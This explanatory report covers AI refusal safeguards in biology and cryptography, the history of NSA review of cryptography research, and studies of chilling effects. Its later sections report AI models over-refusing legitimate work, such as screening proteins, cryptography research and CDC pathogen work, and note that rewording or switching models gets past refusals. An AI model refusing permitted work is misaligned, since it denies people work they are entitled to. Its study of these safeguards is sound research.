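Refusal rates also vary by topic, which the overall scores don't show. On one theme, which SecureBio doesn't name for safety reasons, most of the 52 models answered every dangerous question. Even for the four strictest models, this theme accounted for 42% to 45% of failures to refuse. Only 10 of the 398 dangerous questions drew reliable refusals from all 52 models. BioTIER counts any substantive answer as a failure, even an incomplete or inaccurate one, so these figures overstate how much help a user would get. They might understate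 what a determined attacker could get, since the test doesn't include jailbreaks.

The highest scores may also make the field look better than it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, includes BioTIER results for 13 models. Beam ranked second by refusing 64.6% of the dangerous questions.

A poor classifier can both miss many dangerous requests and block many harmless ones. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose filters on 631 requests to design toxins and 300 harmless requests about proteins. ShieldGemma, used with a model that refused almost nothing, stopped about 25% of the toxin requests and 9.3% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 stopped about 84% and 11.3%. A small classifier the researchers trained for this subject stopped 98.9% and 1.0%. It probably benefited from training examples that came from the same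 protein database as the test requests. Its catch rate fell to 92.0% on requests rewritten to hide their purpose.

### When refusals drop out of the count

A model's apparent accuracy can also depend on how the tester scores a refusal. In August 2026, *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences for danger. Of these, 482 were safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 were ordinary proteins. Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 of the stand-ins and 24 of the ordinary proteins. Sonnet 5 declined to judge 399 stand-ins and 136 ordinary proteins. Haiku 4.5 judged all 844 sequences and called every toxin stand-in safe.

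Ali and colleagues scored the models in two ways, either leaving out refusals or counting them as warnings. The last two rows of the table show results for a third method, calculated from their counts, in which a refusal lets the sequence through.

| Treatment of refusals | Model | Toxin stand-ins caught | Ordinary proteins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Opus 4.8 | 28% | 1.5% |
| Left out | Sonnet 5 | 2% | 0% |
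| Counted as warnings | Opus 4.8 | 83% | 8% |
| Counted as warnings | Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Counted as passes | Opus 4.8 | 7% | 1.4% |
| Counted as passes | Sonnet 5 | 0.4% | 0% |

How to count refusals depends on what a laboratory's software does after one. If the software stops whenever it gets no verdict, a refusal works as a warning, and Opus 4.8 is a fairly useful screen. If the software carries on, the same model stops almost nothing. Leaving refusals out is the most misleading choice, because the models declined toxin stand-ins much more often than ordinary proteins, which made the remaining sequences an unrepresentative sample.

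Even the 83% doesn't show that the models could recognise a toxin. Ali and colleagues point out that refusals may correlate with danger even if the model hasn't judged the sequence. Sonnet 5 declined more than a third of the ordinary proteins, so it may have been reacting partly to the task itself. A specialised classifier set to flag 8% of ordinary proteins, the same share as Opus 4.8, caught 99% of the stand-ins.

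The same choice affects ordinary test scores. On MedQA, Fable 5 scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong, the lowest of the four models in the July study, and 96.6% with refusals left out, the highest. The 96.6% is not quite comparable with the other models' scores, because it covers only the questions Fable 5 answered, while theirs cover nearly all of them. Scoring every model on the same questions would fix this. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one using the fallback model's answers and one counting refusals as failures.

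### What an outsider would need

To work out how often a gate is wrong, an outsider would first need to know the number of queries and blocks in each subject and how the blocks are spread across users. Developers mostly publish overall averages or changes. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks helps biologists, but without the starting rate they can't tell how many fallbacks remain.

The outsider would also need a random sample of blocked exchanges for independent specialists to label. A thousand would be enough to estimate the share of wrong blocks to within about three percentage points. Privacy is an obstacle, because users didn't write their questions for outside reviewers. Some of the material also no longer exists. For business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, OpenAI screens its answers but doesn't keep them.

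Missed dangers take far more work to find in real traffic, as they do in journal submissions. If they are rare, reviewers have to read an enormous number of released answers to find one. It is more practical to test the gate with questions already known to be dangerous, as BioTIER does, and to report the results by topic, at least to the developers. Each result needs a date, because the scores of three of the four models that SecureBio retested in July had changed by 12 to 28 points within weeks. It also needs a note on whether the tester examined the model alone or with its gate. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information when the surrounding safeguards were off, so the finding doesn't show what an ordinary user would have received.

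Finally, somebody would have to compare the blocked model's answers with the fallback model's, because a wrong block does little harm if the two are equally good. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on MedQA, so a medical student would lose very little when the system switched to it. The loss may be larger for rare diseases. On the 104 RareBench cases that Fable 5 answered only after the change of prompt, its first diagnosis was right 39% of the time, compared with 27% for Opus 4.8 on the whole set. Those 104 cases may have been easier than the rest, and only Anthropic can switch off the gate to check.

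## What happened when cryptography was put under review, in 1981 and again in 2026?

Cryptography is the study of making and breaking codes. Designers test a code by having people try to break it, so the same discovery can help a bank protect its payments and help a spy read them. US officials have twice tried to bring this research under review. The first attempt came in the late 1970s, when universities took up a subject that had belonged to intelligence agencies. The second came in 2026, after AI models began finding weaknesses that human experts had missed.

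### A letter, two secrecy orders and two grants

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Until the 1970s it largely controlled what Americans knew about cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Then academics began making their own discoveries, and in 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium on new encryption methods. The speakers included Stanford researchers working on public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key in private.

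Before the symposium, an IEEE member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn that the talks might break the Arms Export Control Act. The act classed some cryptography as a munition, and officials could treat discussing it in front of foreigners as exporting it. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA, as Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. The IEEE went ahead, although faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to ensure legal backing from their universities. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

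The patent office went further in 1978, using its power to keep inventions secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret from everyone except federal agents and told him he could face two years in prison if he didn't. It didn't say why, how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order that June and the engineers' in October.

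The NSA also reviewed some research before it began. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic science, had agreed in 1977 to send the NSA proposals on cryptography, but wouldn't accept objections without reasons. In the summer of 1980, Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, a widely used public-key system. He wrote that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and proposed that both researchers talk to the NSA about funding instead, which would have let the agency put the work through secrecy review. The White House eventually decided that both the NSA and the NSF would keep funding cryptography.

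The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December on the condition that he report any result that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT, where Rivest worked, considered this unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other researchers for comment. Rivest received a grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording.

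### The voluntary plan of 1981

These disputes led the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA, and rejected the idea partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. None of them had sought a security clearance, so they had not seen the evidence. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

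Under the 1981 plan, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each manuscript promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even if the committee sided with the agency, the author and the journal could ignore its recommendation.

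Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued against any restraints, partly because it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also worried that a voluntary system could be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could use the group's report to argue for government controls.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which the agency and the authors resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The field then had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share of its output. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the system was still in use and that the agency had made "only a few requests for changes", though the Council gave no total. At least by then, the voluntary plan had not led to the compulsory review that Davida feared.

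The agency was less satisfied than these figures suggest. Its main fear was a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough that might reach the public before reviewers could stop it. Having reviewed 46 papers without serious trouble was little reassurance. If one paper in 1,000 were a blockbuster, the chance of finding even one among 46 would be

1 − 0.999^46 ≈ 4.5%

Authors also chose whether to submit, so anyone who expected an objection could stay away.

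The NSA could do little to stop a paper it didn't want published. In 1989 Xerox submitted for review a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of its cryptographers, describing two fast ciphers, Khufu and Khafre. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer who had a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it to an internet discussion group. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year.

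### Export limits and the length of a key

While review of papers stayed voluntary, companies needed a licence to export encryption products. In the mid-1990s, most products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and an attacker with no better method has to try every possible string. There are 2^40 possible 40-bit keys, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tried a million keys a second would get through them in 13 days, but it would need nearly 2,300 years for 56-bit keys, because every extra bit doubles the work. The limit therefore kept exported products weak enough for the NSA to break, and eventually for many other people to break too.

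The rules also covered technical data, which brought them into conflict with researchers. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to do so, and officials said he did. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that computer code is speech, and in 1999 two of three appeals judges found that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

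The government changed the rules before they did. In January 2000 it let American companies sell products with keys of any length to most customers abroad after a single technical review. The lawsuit and foreign competition had both put pressure on it. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Foreign buyers who wanted long keys could buy those instead, so the limit was costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from the people it targeted.

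### When secrecy did work

The best evidence for secrecy comes from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977. The NSA had recommended changes, and outsiders suspected the agency of planting a hidden weakness. One change did weaken the cipher considerably, by cutting the key from 128 bits to 56. But other changes appear to have strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that few people then knew about. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the coded versions. In a weak cipher, certain differences turn up more often than they would by chance, and these patterns gradually reveal the key.

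Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, explained in 1994 that the IBM team had known about the attack by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept it secret because publishing it would have helped people break many other ciphers and ended the United States' lead in the field. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990.

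Secrecy therefore lasted about 16 years. DES protected its users from the attack the whole time, while the NSA could presumably use the technique against foreign ciphers. This is close to an ideal result for a secrecy policy, but it left other designers unable to defend against an attack they had never heard of. Biham and Shamir soon used it to break a version of Khafre, one of the ciphers in Merkle's leaked paper. IBM and the NSA also couldn't explain the changes that had made DES stronger, so the suspicion of sabotage lasted for years.

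Wallerstein gives the NSA's general reasons for secrecy. Open research might give foreign governments codes that the agency couldn't break, alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used, or help them break American ones. A published breakthrough could also shorten the working life of code equipment, which stays in use for decades. In 1982 the agency was working on equipment meant to last through 2030, and some machines still in service dated from soon after the Second World War.

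### Models that break codes

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had developed mostly by itself. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that neither affected any system in use. The first was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that reduced the work needed to break its smallest version from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. The discovery took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

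The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack, though still completely impractical. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was right.

Anthropic disclosed both attacks much as a human cryptographer would. It told HAWK's designers in June, consulted academics, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry. It also helped build a public test, CryptanalysisBench, so others could measure how well models break ciphers. But it asked what researchers should do if a model broke something people relied on.

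*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Anthropic did so in October and the other two in November, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

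The public learned of the problem on December 2, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The agency cited recent discoveries by AI companies that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and pointed to RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another common public-key method. Officials said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

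On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards. They did not mention a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks.

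(Anthropic had published different research on the post-quantum standards earlier that week. It described no practical break, but the company was "somewhat less confident in the math" over the long run. Anthropic therefore published one set of findings and withheld another within days. The obvious difference is that the withheld ones concern systems that most of the internet still uses.)

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He didn't name the models or give the reasons. If the report is right, the agency is reviewing whole models before release, which is a much broader review than the one it had for papers.

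More formal rules may follow. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes the news to two people familiar with the matter. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) lists three possibilities:

- security clearances for people doing sensitive AI-driven cryptography work
- limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms
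- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking discovery

The agency responded on December 8, saying, "The NSA is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It described its work with the companies as defence against foreign spies targeting their models, research and people. But it didn't say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial and the reported request could both be true, since the agency might not consider a pause in one field to be slowing technology in general.

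### Anthropic's ban of December 8

On the day of the NSA's statement, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* prohibited customers from using Claude to find new or better attacks on widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that keep it secure. The company also expanded the safeguards on three models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The expanded safeguards cover research into attacks on today's standard algorithms, their post-quantum replacements and the design of secure communication protocols.

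Anthropic doesn't intend to stop anyone from adding encryption to an app, finding bugs in cryptographic code or replacing outdated ciphers. These bugs are mistakes in programming a sound method, and correcting the program fixes them. The ban is aimed at flaws in the method itself, which remain no matter how well the program is written.

The company warned that it might still block legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory and computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. This is hard to avoid because the same research can also break encryption. RSA is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to split a very large number into its two prime factors. Splitting 3,233 into 53 and 61 is easy, but RSA uses numbers with hundreds of digits. A fast method for those would both solve an old problem in number theory and break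 RSA, so a classifier can't separate the research from the attack through closer analysis of the request.

The safeguards also apply to customers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, so even verified security workers can't get help with new attacks on standard ciphers at any tier. Checking identity would do less good here because a penetration tester with permission attacks one company's network, whereas a new attack on RSA would work against everyone who uses RSA, regardless of who discovered it or why.

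Anthropic expects the change to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, or 6 in 100,000. That is an average, and the rate for specialists could be much higher. If researchers in cryptography, number theory and complexity account for one Opus session in 1,000 and receive all of the blocks, the safeguards would affect up to 6% of their sessions. If they account for one in 5,000, the figure rises to 30%. Some of those blocks would be correct. Anthropic's estimate leaves out Fable and Mythos, which a mathematician with a hard problem might prefer.

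The ban probably covers some work that Anthropic itself published in July. HAWK was only a candidate, but AES is one of the most widely used ciphers. An outsider who now asked Opus 5.5 to improve the seven-round attack on AES, or who tested the model with CryptanalysisBench, might well trigger the safeguards.

### The arguments over restriction

The main argument for restriction is that replacing RSA takes time. A software company can often fix a bug within days, but replacing RSA means changing browsers, servers, bank cards and equipment that was never built for updates. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the federal government's deadline is 2030. Anyone who publishes a working attack before then gives it to criminals and foreign governments while most of their targets still have no defence. Intelligence officials also fear that China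 could steal the laboratories' work, so a discovery could be dangerous even if nobody published it.

This is a stronger reason to withhold the details of a known attack than to stop people from looking for new ones. The joint statement defends the search for new attacks on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that people come to trust codes that survive attempts to break them. It cites the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies seem to want this research to continue in their own laboratories while they limit how much of it customers can do with their products.

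Goldwasser's argument depends on how far behind the adversaries are. Wheatley cites an estimate by some experts that the best Chinese models trail American ones by about 90 days. If rivals could repeat a discovery that soon, it would stop being secret long before the world had replaced its codes. But repeating a particular discovery could take longer than the general lag suggests, because a rival would also have to choose the right target and pay for the computing. The December 2 warning made choosing the target easier, because everyone then knew there was something to find.

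Secrecy also does little to protect messages that adversaries have already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can. Delay helps if a message will be worthless in a year, but not much if it has to stay secret for twenty years.

Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, is more worried about who will be able to do research. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but argues that broad restrictions would hamper the engineers who have to understand the new attacks and design replacements. Large companies would probably negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers would go without. Grubbs fears that, over the longer term, cryptographers would move abroad or into the AI laboratories, and the NSA would gain the control over academic cryptography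 that it has wanted for half a century. Colleagues had already told Grubbs that models were refusing ordinary research tasks they would have helped with weeks earlier. These are early anecdotes, and whether review drives people out of a field has to be judged on separate evidence.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, bases its case on the government's record. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 proposal for encryption hardware with spare keys held by government agencies. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned it. Castro's other example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating random numbers for keys, which the government withdrew after the 2013 Snowden leaks exposed secret NSA efforts to undermine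 cryptography.

The Clipper example is good evidence that independent researchers catch mistakes officials miss, but it's weaker evidence about the present dispute, because Blaze could publish the flaw before many people depended on the chip. The random-number standard is more relevant to whether the NSA should see discoveries first. The agency both breaks codes and protects them, so it could use a weakness instead of having it fixed. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert quoted by Wheatley, said outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. In this case the agency did warn people to replace the affected systems, though only after months of private discussion.

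Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts also oppose government controls, which they insist would harm national security. Others in the industry would accept a larger government role. Grubbs reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed government authority over sensitive cryptographic research, and that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, suggested reserving some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

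### Reviewing a paper and refusing to help write it

The main change since 1981 is that the gate now comes before the discovery.

| | Voluntary plan, 1981 | Rules the NSA was reportedly considering, December 2026 | Anthropic's safeguards, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSA, with a committee for appeals | The NSA | Anthropic, through automatic checks |
| What they review | A finished paper | Researchers, and significant findings | A request for help, and the answer |
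| Who comes under it | Authors who choose to take part | AI companies, and possibly their customers | Every customer using the three models |
| Explanation | As far as the NSA could give one | Not known | A category label |
| Can the researcher go ahead? | Yes, and publish | Not known | Yes, without those models |

An author in 1981 already had the result when the NSA reviewed the paper. The NSA could ask for a change, but it couldn't take back what the author knew, and somebody else could leak a refused paper, as happened with Merkle's. A cryptographer whose request Claude blocks may never get a result. This makes Anthropic's gate better at preventing a dangerous discovery but worse at judging one, because there is no finished work to assess. The NSA's reviewers could read a whole proof and ask whether it threatened a real system. An automatic check has to predict where a line of research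 will lead, which the mathematician often doesn't know either.

The reviewers have also lost the advantage of reviewing a small field. In 1981 they dealt with a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they knew more about codes than almost anyone who submitted a paper. In 2026 the feared breakthroughs came from the laboratories' own unreleased models. The NSA learned of them because the companies chose to report them, much as authors had once chosen to submit their manuscripts.

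Researchers can still work without the gatekeeper's approval, but doing so now puts them at a greater disadvantage. Merkle needed nothing from the NSA to design a cipher, and Bernstein could write Snuffle without a licence. Grubbs can likewise go back to pen and paper. But a model took 60 hours to find a weakness in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed, so a cryptographer working by hand will struggle to keep up with one who has such a model. OpenAI is also adding safeguards, which leaves researchers with fewer alternatives. Foreign companies don't have to do the same, though, and a researcher who can run a capable model on a private computer doesn't need anyone's approval.

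## Does review discourage legitimate work?

A gate blocks some work, such as a passage that a reviewer cuts from a memoir, and delays other work, such as an opinion piece that waits months for clearance. It may also lead people never to begin a project, because they expect trouble or are tired of the trouble they've already had. Grubbs fears that restrictions will drive researchers away from cryptography. A count of blocked requests can't show whether restrictions have this effect, because it leaves out projects that were never begun.

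Projects that were never started leave no record, unlike those that were blocked or delayed. Asking people about them is little better than guessing. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who observed that the main evidence of a chilling effect is often a person's own word that they held back. If courts accepted that evidence, anyone who made the claim could prove a chilling effect.

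The alternative is to compare people who face a gate with similar people who don't, before and after it comes into force:

estimated effect = change among people who face the gate − change among similar people who do not

Suppose papers on a newly restricted microbe rise by 20% while papers on a similar, unrestricted one rise by 50%. The restricted field has grown, but it may still have produced a fifth fewer papers than it would have without the restriction. The more closely the two fields match, the more reliable this estimate is. The loss shows a chilling effect only if it exceeds the number of papers that review blocked.

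### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress gave the US patent office the power to keep inventions secret. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 applications, for inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber. An inventor who received an order could not appeal it and, from 1941, faced up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. In November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

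*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this sudden end to study all three harms. Delay is the easiest to see, since an order added about two and a half years to the time a 1940 application took to become a patent, roughly doubling the usual wait.

Gross tested whether firms gave up on affected subjects by studying those that had patents before the war and received at least one secrecy order during it. He checked whether firms were less likely to keep patenting in a technology area if the office had made a larger share of their wartime applications there secret. He estimated that a firm with all its applications in an area made secret became 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50, relative to a firm with almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60. Most of the effect came from firms with the highest shares of secret applications.

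Firms without wartime research contracts from the government had a larger drop, of about 40 points, while contractors had no clear drop. The estimate for small firms is 67 points, but it may be too high, because the small firms that later lost the most to secrecy seem to have been pulling out of those areas before the war. The pre-war figures are too noisy to be sure.

The main rival explanation is that firms kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Patent records can't show whether this happened. Gross argues that large firms would have been the most likely to switch to trade secrets, but patenting fell more among small firms, which suggests that some research did stop. Firms may also have left because wartime demand had ended, but that seems less likely because patenting in the most heavily affected fields grew quickly both before and after the war. That growth also suggests that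 other firms may have filled much of the gap.

To measure commercial use, Gross searched five editions of the Du Pont chemical company's product catalogue for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. A typical edition included about 10% of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy. The 1944 and 1946 editions included almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. Secrecy seems to have delayed commercial use rather than prevented it, though the evidence comes from one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

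Secrecy also affected people who never received an order, since they couldn't build on inventions they hadn't heard of. Gross measured this by how often later patents cited earlier ones. Because the orders ended together, an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. Among firms without government contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, after allowing for differences between technologies and years. The gap was largest in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, but that inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

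Gross rules out fairly well the alternative explanation that officials picked more promising inventions towards the end of the war. Patents that officials reviewed but left public didn't show the same pattern. Neither did firms' citations of their own secret patents, which secrecy shouldn't have affected. Government contractors' inventions also had no detectable loss of citations, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share them with suppliers.

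The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents in other patents and in Google's scanned books. Their use jumped in 1945, relative to new words from public patents, and stayed higher. But ordinary military classification probably helped keep them out of print before then, and a count of printed words can't show what foreign spies had seen.

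### Anthrax and Ebola after 2001

After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, Congress tightened control over dangerous microbes and toxins. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register, accept inspections and submit their staff for security checks. Although these laws restricted possession rather than publication, they gave researchers similar reasons to choose another subject. Morse (2015) reports in *Pathogen Security* that more than one prominent scientist publicly did so.

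Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, used published papers to check whether the laws had discouraged the research they restricted on anthrax and Ebola. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws didn't cover. They found that after 2002, more papers on anthrax and Ebola came out each year, more researchers wrote them, and more organisations worked together.

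The two bad signs were that authors left the restricted fields faster than before, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*, and that each paper cost much more. The table uses the study's figures as Morse reports them. The last column divides each increase by the increase for *Klebsiella*.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by | Relative to *Klebsiella* |
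|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 | – |

The main rival explanation is that funding for this research rose sharply after 2001, and new grants can take years to produce papers. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and had helped to draw up the original controls, adds that the study didn't account for the kind of research being funded. Experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories are expensive with or without security rules. The comparison with *Klebsiella* accounts for costs that rose across biology, such as the growing share of salaries that universities charge to grants, but not for costs that rose only in biodefence. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from the laws.

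The laws also don't easily explain the results for international work. American and foreign scientists collaborated more on Ebola. They collaborated less only on anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, where the rules should have mattered least.

The growth in papers is good evidence against a collapse in research, but it doesn't prove that the laws deterred nobody, since all that money might have produced even more papers without them. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* led with the fall from 17 anthrax papers per million dollars to 3, which gives a gloomier impression than the study as a whole.

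Morse cites a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which over 20% of researchers working with the listed agents said that the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In later interviews by Dias and colleagues, most researchers thought collaboration had increased but found it slower and more tedious. The respondents all worked in the field, so their answers probably understate the effect on people who had left it or never joined.

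### Terrorism articles after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, showing that the NSA was monitoring internet use on a very large scale. Penney tested whether the news discouraged people from reading about terrorism. He took 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terms on a government watch list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them.

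Views immediately dropped by about 30%. Excluding the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers during two conflicts in Gaza, the drop was just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000.

Some of that drop had nothing to do with terrorism, because traffic to all of English Wikipedia fell by 15% in the same month. Penney therefore compared the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles with articles on domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. The terrorism articles lost 26% of their views and the security articles lost 19%. When he corrected for the fact that each month's traffic tends to resemble the previous month's, the losses were 25% and 7%. The terrorism articles thus lost 7 to 18 percentage points more than the security articles, depending on the method.

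The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that the counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That shift might explain the slow decline, but it is unlikely to explain a sudden drop in June. It should also have affected the comparison articles, unless people were especially likely to read about terrorism on their phones.

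News events are harder to rule out. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 presumably raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal. Traffic to articles on security agencies wouldn't necessarily have risen and fallen in the same way. The study makes some chilling effect likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint. That would be consistent with a minority of readers avoiding the topics while most kept reading.

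### What people do after a chatbot refuses

There doesn't appear to be a published survey or controlled study of how biologists, clinicians or security researchers react when an AI gate blocks them. The evidence from 2026 consists of interviews, individual accounts and tests of the models.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for git, a program that tracks changes to code. The system blocked the request. The error message suggested editing it, starting a different task, applying for verified access or, if the refusals continued, switching to an older model. Helton applied and was approved a few days later, so in his case the gate caused a short delay. Other users might have given up after seeing the same message, and people who give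 up don't usually write about it.

A few days can matter more in an emergency. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked CDC researchers who were working with information on pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, interviewed people about AI agents that run biology software. Its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) concludes from the interviews that safeguards often restrict benevolent use. Like the complaints from cryptographers, these reports show that blocks interrupt real work, but not how often people abandon it.

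Switching models should often get a refused question answered. Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put the same biology research prompts to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Rewording may work too, since LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found that refusals depended more on how a request was worded than on the biology. A user who knows this loses a minute, but one who doesn't may conclude that the whole subject is off limits and stop asking questions that the model would have answered.

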